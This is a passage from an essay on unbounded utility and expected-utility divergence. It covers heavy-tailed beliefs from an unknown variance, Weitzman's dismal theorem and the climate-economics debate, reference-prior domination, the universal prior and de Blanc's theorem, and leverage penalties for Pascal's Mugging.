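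However, ordinary convergence also depends on a choice of g. *Asymptotic Stability of Empirical Processes and Related Functionals* (2017) points out that it is what we get when g is bounded. It ignores the size of unlikely prizes, which suits an agent with bounded utility but, for any other agent, assumes the point in dispute. *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals* (2015) notes that convergence based on g is generally stricter, so fewer sequences converge and continuity is a weaker requirement on the agent.

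Hosoya's own condition, sequential continuity, also adapts to the agent's preferences, but less directly. His proof uses the outcomes' utilities to define the growing sets that the condition requires.

The theorem of Delbaen and colleagues avoids the part of the objection about closeness, because it assumes no continuity with respect to nearby lotteries. It still needs g to determine which lotteries are permitted. We could choose g independently of any one person's utility function, for example by using exp(|x|^1.5) for everyone. People with different polynomial or exponential utility functions could then hold the same Gaussian beliefs, and nobody in this group would have to change a forecast because their values changed.

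But an agent whose utility is exp(x²/10) falls outside the group, even though its preferences between simple lotteries satisfy independence and sequential continuity and its utility function is smooth. It must either give up all Gaussian beliefs with a variance of 5 or more or change its preferences. The agent might have excellent evidence for a variance of 6, and caring so much about extreme outcomes doesn't weaken that evidence. Here Hosoya's objection applies to the restriction on belief as well as to the notion of continuity.

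### The four pairings compared

Growth functions also connect the two earlier restrictions. If every continuous growth function must have a finite expectation under a lottery on the real line, the lottery must have compact support, as the earlier proof showed. If every measurable function must have a finite expectation, the lottery must have finite support. Requiring a finite expectation for a single growth function g is less demanding.

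The table assumes that the outcomes are all the real numbers and that g is unbounded:

| Utility functions allowed | Lotteries allowed | Gaussians? | Closed under finite mixtures? | Closed under learning? | Closed under countable mixtures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any measurable function | Finite support | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any continuous function | Compact support | None | Yes | Yes | No |
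| Continuous, growing no faster than g | Finite expectation of g | Depends on g | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bounded and measurable | All | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here, learning means conditioning on an event of positive probability. In the third row, finite mixtures and learning keep the expectation of g finite for the same reasons that they keep a utility function integrable. Updating on a reading from an instrument with Gaussian errors also keeps it finite.

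The first three rows allow the same kinds of learning, but Gaussian beliefs respond much better to surprising evidence. The earlier agent with a uniform belief from 0 to 100 estimated x at 98.1 after an instrument with a standard error of 10 gave a reading of 150. An agent that starts with a Gaussian belief with mean 50 and standard deviation 30 estimates x at 140 after the same reading. After a hundred readings that average 150, its estimate is 149.9, while the first agent's can never exceed 100.

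If the agent can face each outcome for certain, no pairing with unbounded utility can have a "yes" in the last column, because countable mixtures of those certain outcomes include the St. Petersburg lottery. Wakker finds this argument in Grandmont's 1972 proof, which uses closure under countable mixtures to show that utility is bounded.

With a growth function g, the agent can still accept a countable mixture if the weighted sum of the expectations of g under its component lotteries is finite. This is easy to check for one mixture but hard to guarantee in general. With g = exp(|x|^1.5), the agent can accept any single Gaussian, but if it is unsure which Gaussian to believe, it has to check the mixture separately.

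## Gaussian beliefs with an unknown variance

People usually have to estimate a quantity's variance from data, so they are unsure which Gaussian to believe. Their overall belief is then a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Under the most common statistical model of this uncertainty, exponential utility functions no longer have a finite expectation.

### How an unknown variance produces a heavy tail

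Suppose X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance V, and the agent doesn't know V. Statisticians often work with the precision p = 1/V and give it a gamma distribution, because the belief then keeps the same form as data come in. If the average precision is 1, the density of p is proportional to p^(d/2−1) × e^(−dp/2) for some positive number d. The agent's belief about X follows in three steps:

1. Given p, the density of X at x is proportional to p^(1/2) × e^(−px²/2).
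2. Multiplying this by the density of p gives p^((d+1)/2−1) × e^(−p(d+x²)/2).
3. Adding up over all values of p gives a constant times (d + x²)^(−(d+1)/2).

This is the Student-t distribution with d degrees of freedom. Far from zero, its density falls only as fast as 1/|x|^(d+1). If d is 3, the probability that X exceeds 5 is about 1 in 130, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a standard Gaussian.

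Exponentials outgrow every power of x, so the expectation of exp(aX) is infinite for every a except 0. We can also see this by first fixing the variance V. The expectation is then exp(a²V/2), as for any Gaussian with a known variance. This is finite for each V, just as the expectation was finite for each possible box of tickets. But it grows exponentially with V, while the density of V falls only like a power, so the average over V is infinite.

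More data can't remove the problem. If the mean is known, each observation adds one degree of freedom. After a thousand observations, the belief looks almost exactly like a Gaussian, but its tails still follow a power law. Polynomial utility functions can still have finite expectations, because |X|^k has a finite expectation whenever k is below d, the number of degrees of freedom. An agent whose utility equals x therefore has a finite expected utility whenever d is greater than one.

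### Risk aversion and Geweke's result

The standard utility functions for consumption, with parameter θ, have constant relative risk aversion, so an agent's attitude to gaining or losing a given percentage of its consumption doesn't depend on how much it consumes. If X is the logarithm of consumption, these functions are exponential in X, with a = 1 − θ. A Student-t belief about X therefore makes expected utility infinite in size unless θ is 1.

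In the earlier example, an agent with θ = 3 valued a log-normal lottery with a median of 100,000 euros at about 78,000 euros. If the agent instead has to estimate the variance and gives the precision a gamma distribution, its expected utility is minus infinity, so it would rather have one cent for certain than the lottery. If θ is below 1, expected utility is plus infinity, and no sum of money is as good as the lottery.

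In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), John Geweke found that under constant relative risk aversion, small changes in distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Nordhaus (2010) summarises some of the examples in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. If consumption is log-normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every θ. If the agent has to learn both and uses the usual gamma model for the precision, expected utility is infinite in size unless θ is 1. Gaussian uncertainty about the mean alone would leave expected utility finite, because X would still be Gaussian, with a larger variance.

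Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, try to reconcile this utility function with realistic data. They multiply a Gaussian density by a polynomial, which allows for skewness and more frequent extreme values, and fit the result to 598 months of growth in US consumption, where extreme months were much more common than a Gaussian would predict. The expectation of exp(aX) is then a Gaussian's expectation multiplied by a polynomial in a, so it is finite. It stays finite if the agent is unsure of the polynomial's coefficients, as long as their averages are finite. But their argument about learning keeps the variance of the underlying Gaussian fixed. If the agent also gives the precision of that Gaussian a gamma distribution, the expectation becomes infinite again.

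### Which beliefs about the variance are safe?

The expectation of exp(aX) is finite exactly when exp(a²V/2) has a finite expectation. It therefore depends on how quickly the agent's belief in high variances fades:

| Belief about the spread of X | Expectation of exp(aX), for a other than 0 |
|---|---|
| Variance certainly below b² | At most exp(a²b²/2) |
| Variance exponential with rate r | 2r/(2r − a²) if a² is below 2r, otherwise infinite |
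| Standard deviation exponential | Infinite |
| Precision gamma | Infinite |

In the second row, the average variance is 1/r. If r is 1, the expectation of e^X is 2, but the expectation of e^(1.5X) is infinite. In the third row, the density of the standard deviation s falls like e^(−rs), too slowly to offset the growth of exp(a²s²/2).

The first row works like compact support, except that the agent must be certain of an upper limit on the variance instead of on X itself. The choice of limit can matter just as much. If the agent starts with the gamma belief that led to three degrees of freedom and rules out standard deviations above 5, the expectation of e^X is about 440. If it rules out only those above 10, the expectation is about 2 × 10¹⁷, even though the original belief gave standard deviations between 5 and 10 a probability of only about 0.9%.

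An agent can avoid a hard limit by giving V the positive half of a Gaussian distribution, which makes the expectation of exp(aX) finite for every a. But the agent needs to know the width of that half-Gaussian. If it is uncertain about the width and gives 1/width² a gamma distribution, the expectation is infinite again, so the agent has the same problem with the width that it had with V.

Even after the agent collects data, whether its expected utility is finite depends on what it believed about extreme variances beforehand. For a very large standard deviation s, each observation multiplies the agent's belief by roughly 1/s, whatever the observation was, so a thousand observations multiply it by roughly s^(−1000). This makes large values far less probable, but it can't turn a tail that falls like a power into one that falls exponentially. For the exponential belief in the table, the threshold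 for a² stays at 2r however much data the agent collects.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy faces this problem in practice. He asks how much consumption people should give up today for a guaranteed extra unit in about two centuries. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. Under constant relative risk aversion with coefficient θ, the answer is the expectation of exp(−θY), multiplied by a discount for time. If Y is Gaussian with a known variance, this expectation is finite. If Y has a Student-t distribution, it is infinite for every positive θ, even for logarithmic utility.

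The general result has four premises:

1. Relative risk aversion stays above some positive number at every level of consumption.
2. Y equals a known mean plus sZ, where Z is a random shock and s is an unknown scale.
3. Before seeing data, the agent's belief about s is proportional to s^(−k) for some k. A belief of this form does not depend on the unit in which s is measured.
4. The agent has only finitely many observations.

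Z doesn't have to be Gaussian. If it is uniform between two limits, Y has compact support for any given s. But the agent doesn't know s, so it is not certain of any limit on Y, and its belief about Y still has a power-law tail.

Weitzman then prevents the infinite answer by setting a lower limit D on consumption. He links D to the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If θ is 2, D is about 1% of today's consumption when this value is 100 times a person's consumption, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. Weitzman thinks the corresponding value for civilisation as a whole could be much higher, and nobody knows what it is. His "dismal theorem" states that as this value rises and D approaches zero, the price people should pay for the sure unit grows without limit, however many observations they have.

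The choice of D can matter long before consumption gets close to zero. Suppose Y has a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, centred on 0, and θ is 2. With no time discounting, the sure unit is worth about 150 units today if D is 1% of today's consumption, and about 4,000 if D is 0.1%.

### Cutting off a heavy tail

With a light tail, an economist can ignore sufficiently extreme outcomes and still get an accurate answer. Weitzman argues that a heavy tail allows no such approximation in general, because the answer depends on where the economist cuts it off. The table shows the expectation of e^X for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom:

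| Cut-off | Chance that X exceeds it | Expectation of e^X below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 14 |
| 20 | 1 in 7,300 | 13,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 58,000 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |

For a standard Gaussian, the expectation is 1.65 at all three cut-offs. For the Student-t distribution, moving the cut-off from 20 to 40 adds outcomes with a total probability of about 0.01% but multiplies the expectation by 27 million.

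Cutting off the tail works much better with more data. Suppose the agent has made a hundred observations with an average square of 1, and its prior for the standard deviation s was proportional to 1/s. The Student-t distribution then has a hundred degrees of freedom, and any cut-off between 10 and 350 gives an expectation of about 1.67. Beyond that, the expectation grows rapidly, reaching about 4 × 10¹¹ at a cut-off of 400. Few forecasters would worry about values above 350, since their probability is below 10⁻¹⁵⁵.

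This is consistent with Weitzman, who accepts that for any fixed D, enough data make extreme outcomes unimportant. He thinks we don't have enough data about extreme climate change, because we have never experienced anything like it. His argument is therefore stronger the less we know. The infinite expectation at a hundred degrees of freedom is a much weaker reason for concern than the sensitivity at three.

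### Does climate change have such a tail?

Weitzman based his estimates on 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. After allowing for further releases of greenhouse gases as the planet warms, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude. Nordhaus objects that they come from averaging the studies' 95th percentiles, which does not give the 95th percentile of the combined evidence. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the average gives far too much weight to the uncertainty in the smaller study.

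Climate sensitivity can also have a heavy tail because of feedbacks, an argument that *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) takes from work by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. For example, warming melts ice, which makes the planet darker and causes more warming. If f measures the total strength of such feedbacks, climate sensitivity is about 1.2/(1 − f) degrees, which grows without limit as f approaches 1. Even if belief about f is Gaussian with a known variance, belief about climate sensitivity has a heavy tail, because its density falls only like the inverse square of the temperature.

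Nordhaus suggests cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at around 12°C. He relies on ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica, which show how temperature and carbon dioxide have varied together over 400,000 years. A simple estimate from this record puts climate sensitivity at about 11°C, and he argues that this overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature because warming also releases carbon dioxide. The record is evidence against very high values, but the estimate depends on a statistical model that could be wrong, so it can't justify complete certainty that sensitivity is below the cutoff. Weitzman also argues that a limit on temperature wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how bad life would be at the highest temperatures allowed.

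The heavy tail also has to apply to the right quantity. Nordhaus shows that if the density of consumption c falls like c^k as c approaches zero, expected utility is finite whenever θ is below k + 2, so a heavy tail alone isn't enough to make it infinite. He looked at ten-year falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that their tail was too light for the dismal theorem, unless people are more risk-averse than economists usually find.

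However, Nordhaus's tail is a power law in consumption, and so exponential in the logarithm of consumption, while Weitzman's is a power law in the logarithm and therefore much heavier. We can't determine from past recessions and wars which is right for losses far greater than any country has suffered.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts give us no reason to prefer one policy to another. Others have argued that even if the *first* unit sent to the future has infinite value, it doesn't follow that people should send everything they have. Once a finite amount is sure to arrive, future consumption can't fall to zero, and the value of sending more becomes finite.

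Millner replies that we can't send consumption to the future with certainty, because catastrophic warming remains possible under a wide range of policies. In his example, consumption and the probability density of temperature both fall like the inverse square of temperature. Expected utility is then finite only if θ is below 1.5, or below about 1.15 if damage grows as fast as Weitzman suggested in later work. Both limits are below 2, a value economists commonly use for θ.

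Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, look for the tail in three computer models of climate and the economy. They run each model 100,000 times with different inputs and record the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They then estimate its tail index, the power at which the probability of extreme values falls. A tail index below 1 means that the average is infinite. With θ = 1 and future welfare discounted at 1% a year, their main estimates are:

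| Model or data | Tail index | Finite average? |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | About 9 | Yes |
| PAGE | About 3.5 | Yes |
| FUND, extra weight on losses to the poor | About 0.6 | No |
| FUND, no extra weight | About 1.0 | Unclear |
| 2,786 published estimates, various discount rates | 1.1 to 1.2 | Unclear |

At a discount rate of 3%, the tail index for FUND rises to about 3.5 and the average is finite. At 0.1%, the index is below 1 with or without the extra weight. Anthoff and Tol conclude that the evidence is mixed and they can't reject the dismal theorem.

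I read these results mainly as evidence about how economists build models. PAGE, for example, draws its inputs from triangular distributions, which have upper and lower limits. Its light tail may therefore reflect the modellers' choice of limits more than anything known about the climate. The test also estimates the tail from the largest values in a finite simulation, and still larger values may behave differently.

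### Changing the utility function instead

An infinite price for one unit of future consumption is hard to take literally. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If θ is above 1 and consumption could fall to zero, people should pay this even if the probability of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Weitzman came to agree that the infinite result was absurd, and in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013) he treats it as a warning that economists should examine extreme losses before leaving them out.

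One response is to limit marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. Millner describes calculations by Robert Pindyck in which marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls below a certain level. Expectations are then finite, and depending on the level chosen, people may prefer a heavy-tailed distribution to a light-tailed one. Millner prefers a smooth function, in which utility is proportional to −(h + c/θ)^(1−θ), where c is consumption, h is positive and θ is above 1. This function behaves like one with constant relative risk aversion when consumption is high, but stays finite when consumption reaches zero.

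The choice of h still matters. When Millner gives the logarithm of consumption an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, raising h from 0.001 to 1 lowers the value of the sure future unit by a factor of about 10⁸. Raising h further makes little difference. He correctly adds that bounded utility makes the *ranking* of policies insensitive to events of very low probability, even when h is tiny, but how low the probability must be depends on h. Suppose utilities span a range B and two policies differ in expected utility by m. Changes to their outcomes can't reverse the ranking if they affect only events with a total probability below m/(2B). As h approaches zero, B grows without limit, so this threshold approaches zero.

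In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) identify which utility functions are compatible with heavy tails. They assume that as people get richer, relative risk aversion never falls and absolute risk aversion, −u″(c)/u′(c), never rises. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then finite under every distribution they consider if and only if the integral of absolute risk aversion from zero to some positive level of consumption is finite. With constant relative risk aversion, absolute risk aversion is θ/c, and the integral is infinite. With the exponential utility function −e^(−c), absolute risk aversion is always 1, so the integral is finite. Ikefuji and colleagues therefore attribute the dismal theorem to an incompatible choice of utility and belief. They report that compatible choices give fairly stable policies in a simple model of climate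 and the economy.

Their condition keeps the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite, but expected utility can still be infinite. The utility function √(1 + c) satisfies the condition because its marginal utility never exceeds ½. But if the logarithm of consumption has a Student-t distribution, the expectation of √(1 + c) is infinite because of the chance that people become extremely rich. The exponential function avoids this because it stays between −1 and 0 for all positive consumption. Millner's function is also bounded, so both give up unbounded utility, as the defence from physics did.

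Even then, adding up utilities across people can bring the problem back. Millner considers a population in which everyone has the same consumption c and the utility function −(v + c)^(−φ), where v is positive and the same for everyone but φ varies. Each person's utility is bounded. But if v is 0.1 and φ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, total utility is minus infinity whenever consumption is below about 27% of its present level, because a tiny share of the population is extremely averse to such losses. The average over people diverges in the same way as the average over variances, even though consumption has not fallen to zero and the distribution of φ has no heavy tail.

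## Allowing only beliefs derived from one reference prior

More data didn't thin the tails of a belief about an unknown variance, because those tails came from the agent's prior. This suggests restricting the prior and then letting the agent update on evidence. A commenter in the 2022 forum debate proposed a condition of this kind, which uses a single distribution P as a reference prior for all of an agent's beliefs.

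### The domination condition

The agent may hold a belief Q if there is some number c above 0 such that, for every event E,

P(E) ≥ c × Q(E).

In that case P dominates Q. Q can assign an event a higher probability than P does, but at most 1/c times as high, and c is the same for every event.

Any utility function u that is integrable under P is then also integrable under Q:

1. Under any lottery, the expected absolute value of u equals the area under a curve that shows, for each t from 0 upwards, the probability that |u| exceeds t.
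2. By the condition, the curve for Q is never more than 1/c times as high as the curve for P.
3. The area under it is therefore at most 1/c times as large, and so finite.

For example, let P be the belief that a fair coin first lands heads on toss n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and let utility be 1.9ⁿ. Expected utility is 19 under P and at most 19,000 under any belief with c = 1/1,000.

Learning keeps the agent inside the permitted set. If it starts with P and learns an event A of positive probability, the new probability of E is P(E and A)/P(A), which is at most P(E)/P(A), so the condition holds with c = P(A). If the agent then learns a second event, to which it assigns probability q after learning A, the condition holds with c = q × P(A).

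A second commenter suggested permitting the beliefs an agent can reach from its prior with finitely many bits of evidence, where an observation of probability 2⁻ⁿ counts as n bits. This is the same restriction. Suppose Q satisfies the condition, and let r(x) be the ratio of Q's density to P's at x, which is at most 1/c. Suppose also that a test comes out positive with probability c × r(x) when the outcome is x. Under P, a positive result has probability c, so it counts as log₂(1/c) bits, and an agent who updates on it by Bayes's rule ends up with exactly Q. Finite mixtures of permitted beliefs are also permitted, and so are countable mixtures if some fixed number of bits is enough to reach every component.

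We can't relax the restriction on belief without giving up some utility functions. If r has no upper limit, there are disjoint events A₁, A₂, A₃, … of positive probability under P, with r at least 2ⁿ throughout Aₙ. Let utility be 1/(2ⁿP(Aₙ)) on each Aₙ and 0 elsewhere. Each Aₙ then adds 2⁻ⁿ to expected utility under P, so the total is 1. Under Q, each Aₙ adds at least 1, so expected utility is infinite.

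The reference prior also affects which outcomes the agent can be certain of. If P gives positive probability to every outcome on an infinite list, the agent may hold any belief with finite support, including certainty of any one outcome. If P is Gaussian, the agent can never be certain of an exact value, because P gives each value probability zero. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method then can't determine the utility of a single outcome by offering it for certain, but it can still compare narrow ranges of outcomes.

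### Which Gaussians a Gaussian allows

Let P be a standard Gaussian, and let Q be a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. The density ratio is

r(x) = (1/s) × exp(x²/2 − (x − m)²/(2s²)).

If s is below 1, the ratio peaks at x = m/(1 − s²), where it equals (1/s) × exp(m²/(2(1 − s²))), so the agent may hold Q whatever its mean. If s is 1, the ratio is exp(mx − m²/2), which grows without limit in one direction unless m is 0. If s is above 1, the ratio grows without limit in both directions.

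| Mean of Q | Standard deviation of Q | Largest density ratio | Bits of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 807 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 34 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.6 × 10⁹⁸ | 326 |
| 0.1 | 1 | No limit | No finite number |
| 0 | 1.1 | No limit | No finite number |

The fifth row excludes a belief that nobody could tell apart from P in practice. Its density ratio doesn't reach 1,000 until x is about 69 standard deviations from the centre.

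An agent who learns only from instruments with Gaussian errors never needs the excluded beliefs. After a reading whose error has variance v, the agent's belief has variance v/(1 + v), which is always below 1.

But people sometimes become less certain. Suppose P summarises several weighings of a parcel, and the agent then hears that the scales may have been faulty. The agent might sensibly increase the standard deviation to 1.1. Compared with P, the wider belief makes values near 5 about 8 times as likely, values near 10 about 5,300 times and values near 20 about 10¹⁵ times. This ratio grows without limit, so no single c is large enough.

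The variance can grow. If the agent learns only that x is more than 2 away from zero, which has a probability of about 4.6%, the standard deviation of its belief rises from 1 to 2.4. But no value becomes more than 22 times as likely as before. Evidence can move belief away from the centre or make the far tails fall faster, but it can't make them fall more slowly than P's tails.

A Bayesian would reply that P should have allowed for faulty scales from the start. Let P be a mixture with weight 0.99 on the standard Gaussian and 0.01 on one with standard deviation 3. An agent who learns that the scales were faulty then moves to the wider Gaussian, with c = 0.01. This works, but the reference prior then has to include every doubt that could justify a heavier tail.

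If P has density proportional to exp(−|x|^1.5), it dominates every Gaussian, so no Gaussian is excluded, and every polynomial or exponential utility function is integrable under it. The growth function exp(|x|^1.5) gave the same compromise. However, some of the permitted beliefs are very far from P. A standard Gaussian is less than one bit away, but one with standard deviation 3 is about 885 bits away, and one with standard deviation 10 about 1.2 million. This P still excludes the Student-t beliefs that come from an unknown variance. A Student-t reference prior would admit many of them, but no exponential utility function would be integrable under it.

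### The universal prior

A reference prior that suits one quantity may be wrong for another, so a prior that assumes as little as possible would help. The best-known candidate comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s on inductive inference. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and a program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million. Since some programs run forever without producing anything, the weights of the predictions may add up to less than 1, and mathematicians call the result a universal semi-measure.

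The universal prior dominates every belief that a computer can approximate from below, with a constant c that depends on the length of the program needed. These beliefs include every Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation a program can compute, and the Student-t distributions. The commenter who proposed the domination condition suggested combining these beliefs with the utility functions that are integrable under the universal prior.

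The permitted set doesn't depend on the programming language either. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine that runs the programs changes the bounds for Solomonoff's method only by a constant. A constant factor can't make an infinite expectation finite. But they also show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI, an idealised agent that uses such a prior to choose its actions, misbehave drastically.

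The difficulty is on the side of utility. Take any utility function that a program can compute and that has no upper limit. A short program can then run a St. Petersburg lottery:

1. Toss a simulated coin until it lands heads, and call the number of tosses n.
2. Go through the possible outcomes one by one until one has a utility of at least 2ⁿ.
3. Produce that outcome.

The search always ends, because utility has no upper limit. If the program takes 1,000 bits, the universal prior gives this lottery a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times infinity is infinite. The same argument works for utility without a lower limit. The prior therefore allows nearly every belief one could describe, but the only computable utility functions it allows are bounded.

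Observation doesn't help, because some hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly whatever it is. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a program that contains a complete record of everything the agent has seen so far and then simulates f(m) long, happy lives. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the program's weight is roughly a constant divided by m, however fast f grows. If f(m) equals m, each such hypothesis adds about the same amount to expected utility, and the paper's example uses a function that grows enormously faster.

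### De Blanc's theorem

A more general result comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. The environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number as input and returns another, and the agent already knows its output for finitely many inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that gives an output for every input and agrees with the known data. They may include uncomputable functions too.
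- Each of these computable functions has positive probability, and some computable rule assigns every program a positive number that is no greater than the probability of the function it computes, whenever that function is one of them. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable.
- The absolute value of utility is never smaller than that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of trying any new input is then undefined, because infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1 in absolute value. Therefore, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

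The proof relies on how quickly the outputs of short programs can grow. We number all programs, choose an untested input k, and let B(j) be the largest output on k among programs numbered up to j that finish on k. No computable function stays above B from some point on. If one did, adding a constant would give a computable function F that was above B everywhere. But we could write a program that finds its own number p and outputs F(p), so B(p) would be at least F(p), a contradiction.

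De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis that reproduces the known data and, for any other input, returns the first outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as that program's output on k. The second condition gives a computable upper limit on the reciprocal of each hypothesis's probability. B exceeds that limit infinitely often, and each time it does, some hypothesis has a utility at least as large as the reciprocal of its probability.

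Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of observations. If a program can find observation histories with provably unlimited utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in this way, expected utility is always undefined.

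The same paper lists ways to avoid the result, the simplest of which is to bound utility. Utility could also depend on something besides the agent's observations, which de Blanc finds plausible because people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. The theorem would then no longer apply, but expected utility still might not be finite. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility is the length of the shortest program that produces the observations. Its expectation is finite if program number n has weight 2⁻ⁿ, because describing n takes only about log₂ n bits, but not if the weights fall with program length, as in Solomonoff's prior, because the number of programs grows so quickly with length.

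### Lowering the prior when the stakes are high

Another approach changes the prior to suit the utility function. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* considers a stranger who claims supernatural powers and offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, in exchange for five dollars. A prior that penalises only complexity does not protect against this offer, because a googolplex is easy to describe. A scenario that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a weight below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is enough to offset a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, but offsetting a googolplex would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits.

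The "leverage penalty" divides the probability of a hypothesis by the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it, arguing that very few people can be in a unique position to decide the fate of many others. If at most ten people can each be responsible for what happens to N people, a person picked at random is very unlikely to be one of those ten.

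With this penalty alone, the expected number of lives saved can still be infinite. If the agent has a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 and so on, each possibility adds one life to the total. Yudkowsky therefore combines this penalty with the penalty for complexity. A program of n bits in which the agent can save N lives then has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ/N, so it adds 2⁻ⁿ to the total. These amounts have a finite sum.

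The penalised prior can serve as a reference prior, and every belief the agent can reach from it by finite evidence then also has finite expected utility. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior because it violates the second condition. Working out the penalty for a hypothesis would require running its program to see how much utility it produces. Some programs never finish, and no computable rule can give a positive lower limit on the probabilities of all the hypotheses in advance.

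The drawback is that the agent is extremely reluctant to believe some claims. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose simple equations explain dark energy and fit the data from every telescope. If the equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, a colleague who applies the penalty must reject them, since no human could receive the roughly 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence needed to overcome it. Smaller stakes don't cause this problem. If the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and depends on the people alive early on, the penalty against being one of them is about 10⁶⁸ to 1. Overcoming that penalty takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room.

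The agent's behaviour is less strange than its beliefs. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if the offer is genuine. The probability of saving N lives rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is. The agent hands over five dollars while remaining practically certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever, and would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong. Replacing the prior in this way is sensible, but it isn't Bayesian updating, so the guarantee of finite expected utility no longer applies.

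### Should belief depend on what one values?

A penalty that depends on utility again makes belief depend on values. Someone who values every additional life equally must reject the dark-energy equations, while someone with bounded utility may accept them. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* tries to answer the objection that an agent seems to engage in motivated reasoning if it is extremely confident a claim is false because it dislikes the consequences. According to this objection, the agent should form its beliefs first and then decide what to do.

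The post replies that all learning depends on an assumption that evidence can't justify. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally likely beforehand, then even after 99 heads the last toss has an even chance of landing tails. To learn anything, the agent has to assume that simple patterns are more probable. The best defence of that assumption may also be that we can't act sensibly without it. A commenter objects that usefulness would justify too many assumptions. Someone could favour simple hypotheses but make an exception for one complicated hypothesis they happen to prefer, and they would learn just as well in almost every case.

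People with different values can share a preference for simple hypotheses and still settle factual disagreements with evidence, but a penalty tied to each person's utility prevents this. The comparison with simplicity shows that a prior needs some support from outside the evidence, but it doesn't show that this support may come from the agent's own wishes.

Hanson's argument is better in this respect because it concerns a factual matter, how rarely anyone has great influence. But a penalty based on a count of people works only for utility functions that grow no faster than the count. If utility is the square of the number N of people saved, dividing the probability by N still leaves a contribution proportional to N. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises a further worry about beings that matter morally but never make decisions. A hypothesis could include any number of them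 without making the agent's position unusual among decision-makers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has tried to use experience to justify scepticism about large effects. He suggests a normal or log-normal prior for the value of one's actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent with the normal version as its reference prior could never adopt a wider Gaussian. The dogmatism post questions whether we can learn enough about extraordinary decisions from ordinary ones to justify such confidence, and favours assuming the penalty before any experience.

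### Universes that are large for everyone

Christiano replied that a leverage penalty doesn't make enormous populations improbable. It may be very unlikely that one person's decision settles the fate of an enormous population, but the universe could contain that many people without giving anyone special influence. If a world can contain a googolplex of people whose fate depends on one decision, another can contain a googolplex of people who are all making ordinary decisions.

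Suppose a program of n bits describes a world with N people in ordinary situations. An agent who lives there is not in an unusual position, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to divide the weight by N. That world then contributes about 2⁻ⁿ × N to expected utility, and since N can grow far faster than 2ⁿ, the sum over all such worlds is infinite. The agent's own actions make little difference to the total value of its world. But if a fixed share of the N people reason as the agent does and reach the same decisions, its choice is correlated with theirs, and the difference in value between two options is also proportional to N.

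One commenter described a penalty that would cover this case. It lowers each hypothesis's weight according to the gap between the best and worst expected utility that any policy could achieve if the hypothesis were true. If the choices of all N people are treated as one policy, this gap grows with N, and so does the penalty. However, the agent must then be almost certain that the universe is small, or that decisions in it hardly matter, whatever astronomers find. The rarity of influential people doesn't support that belief, and the commenter doubted that the penalty was useful.

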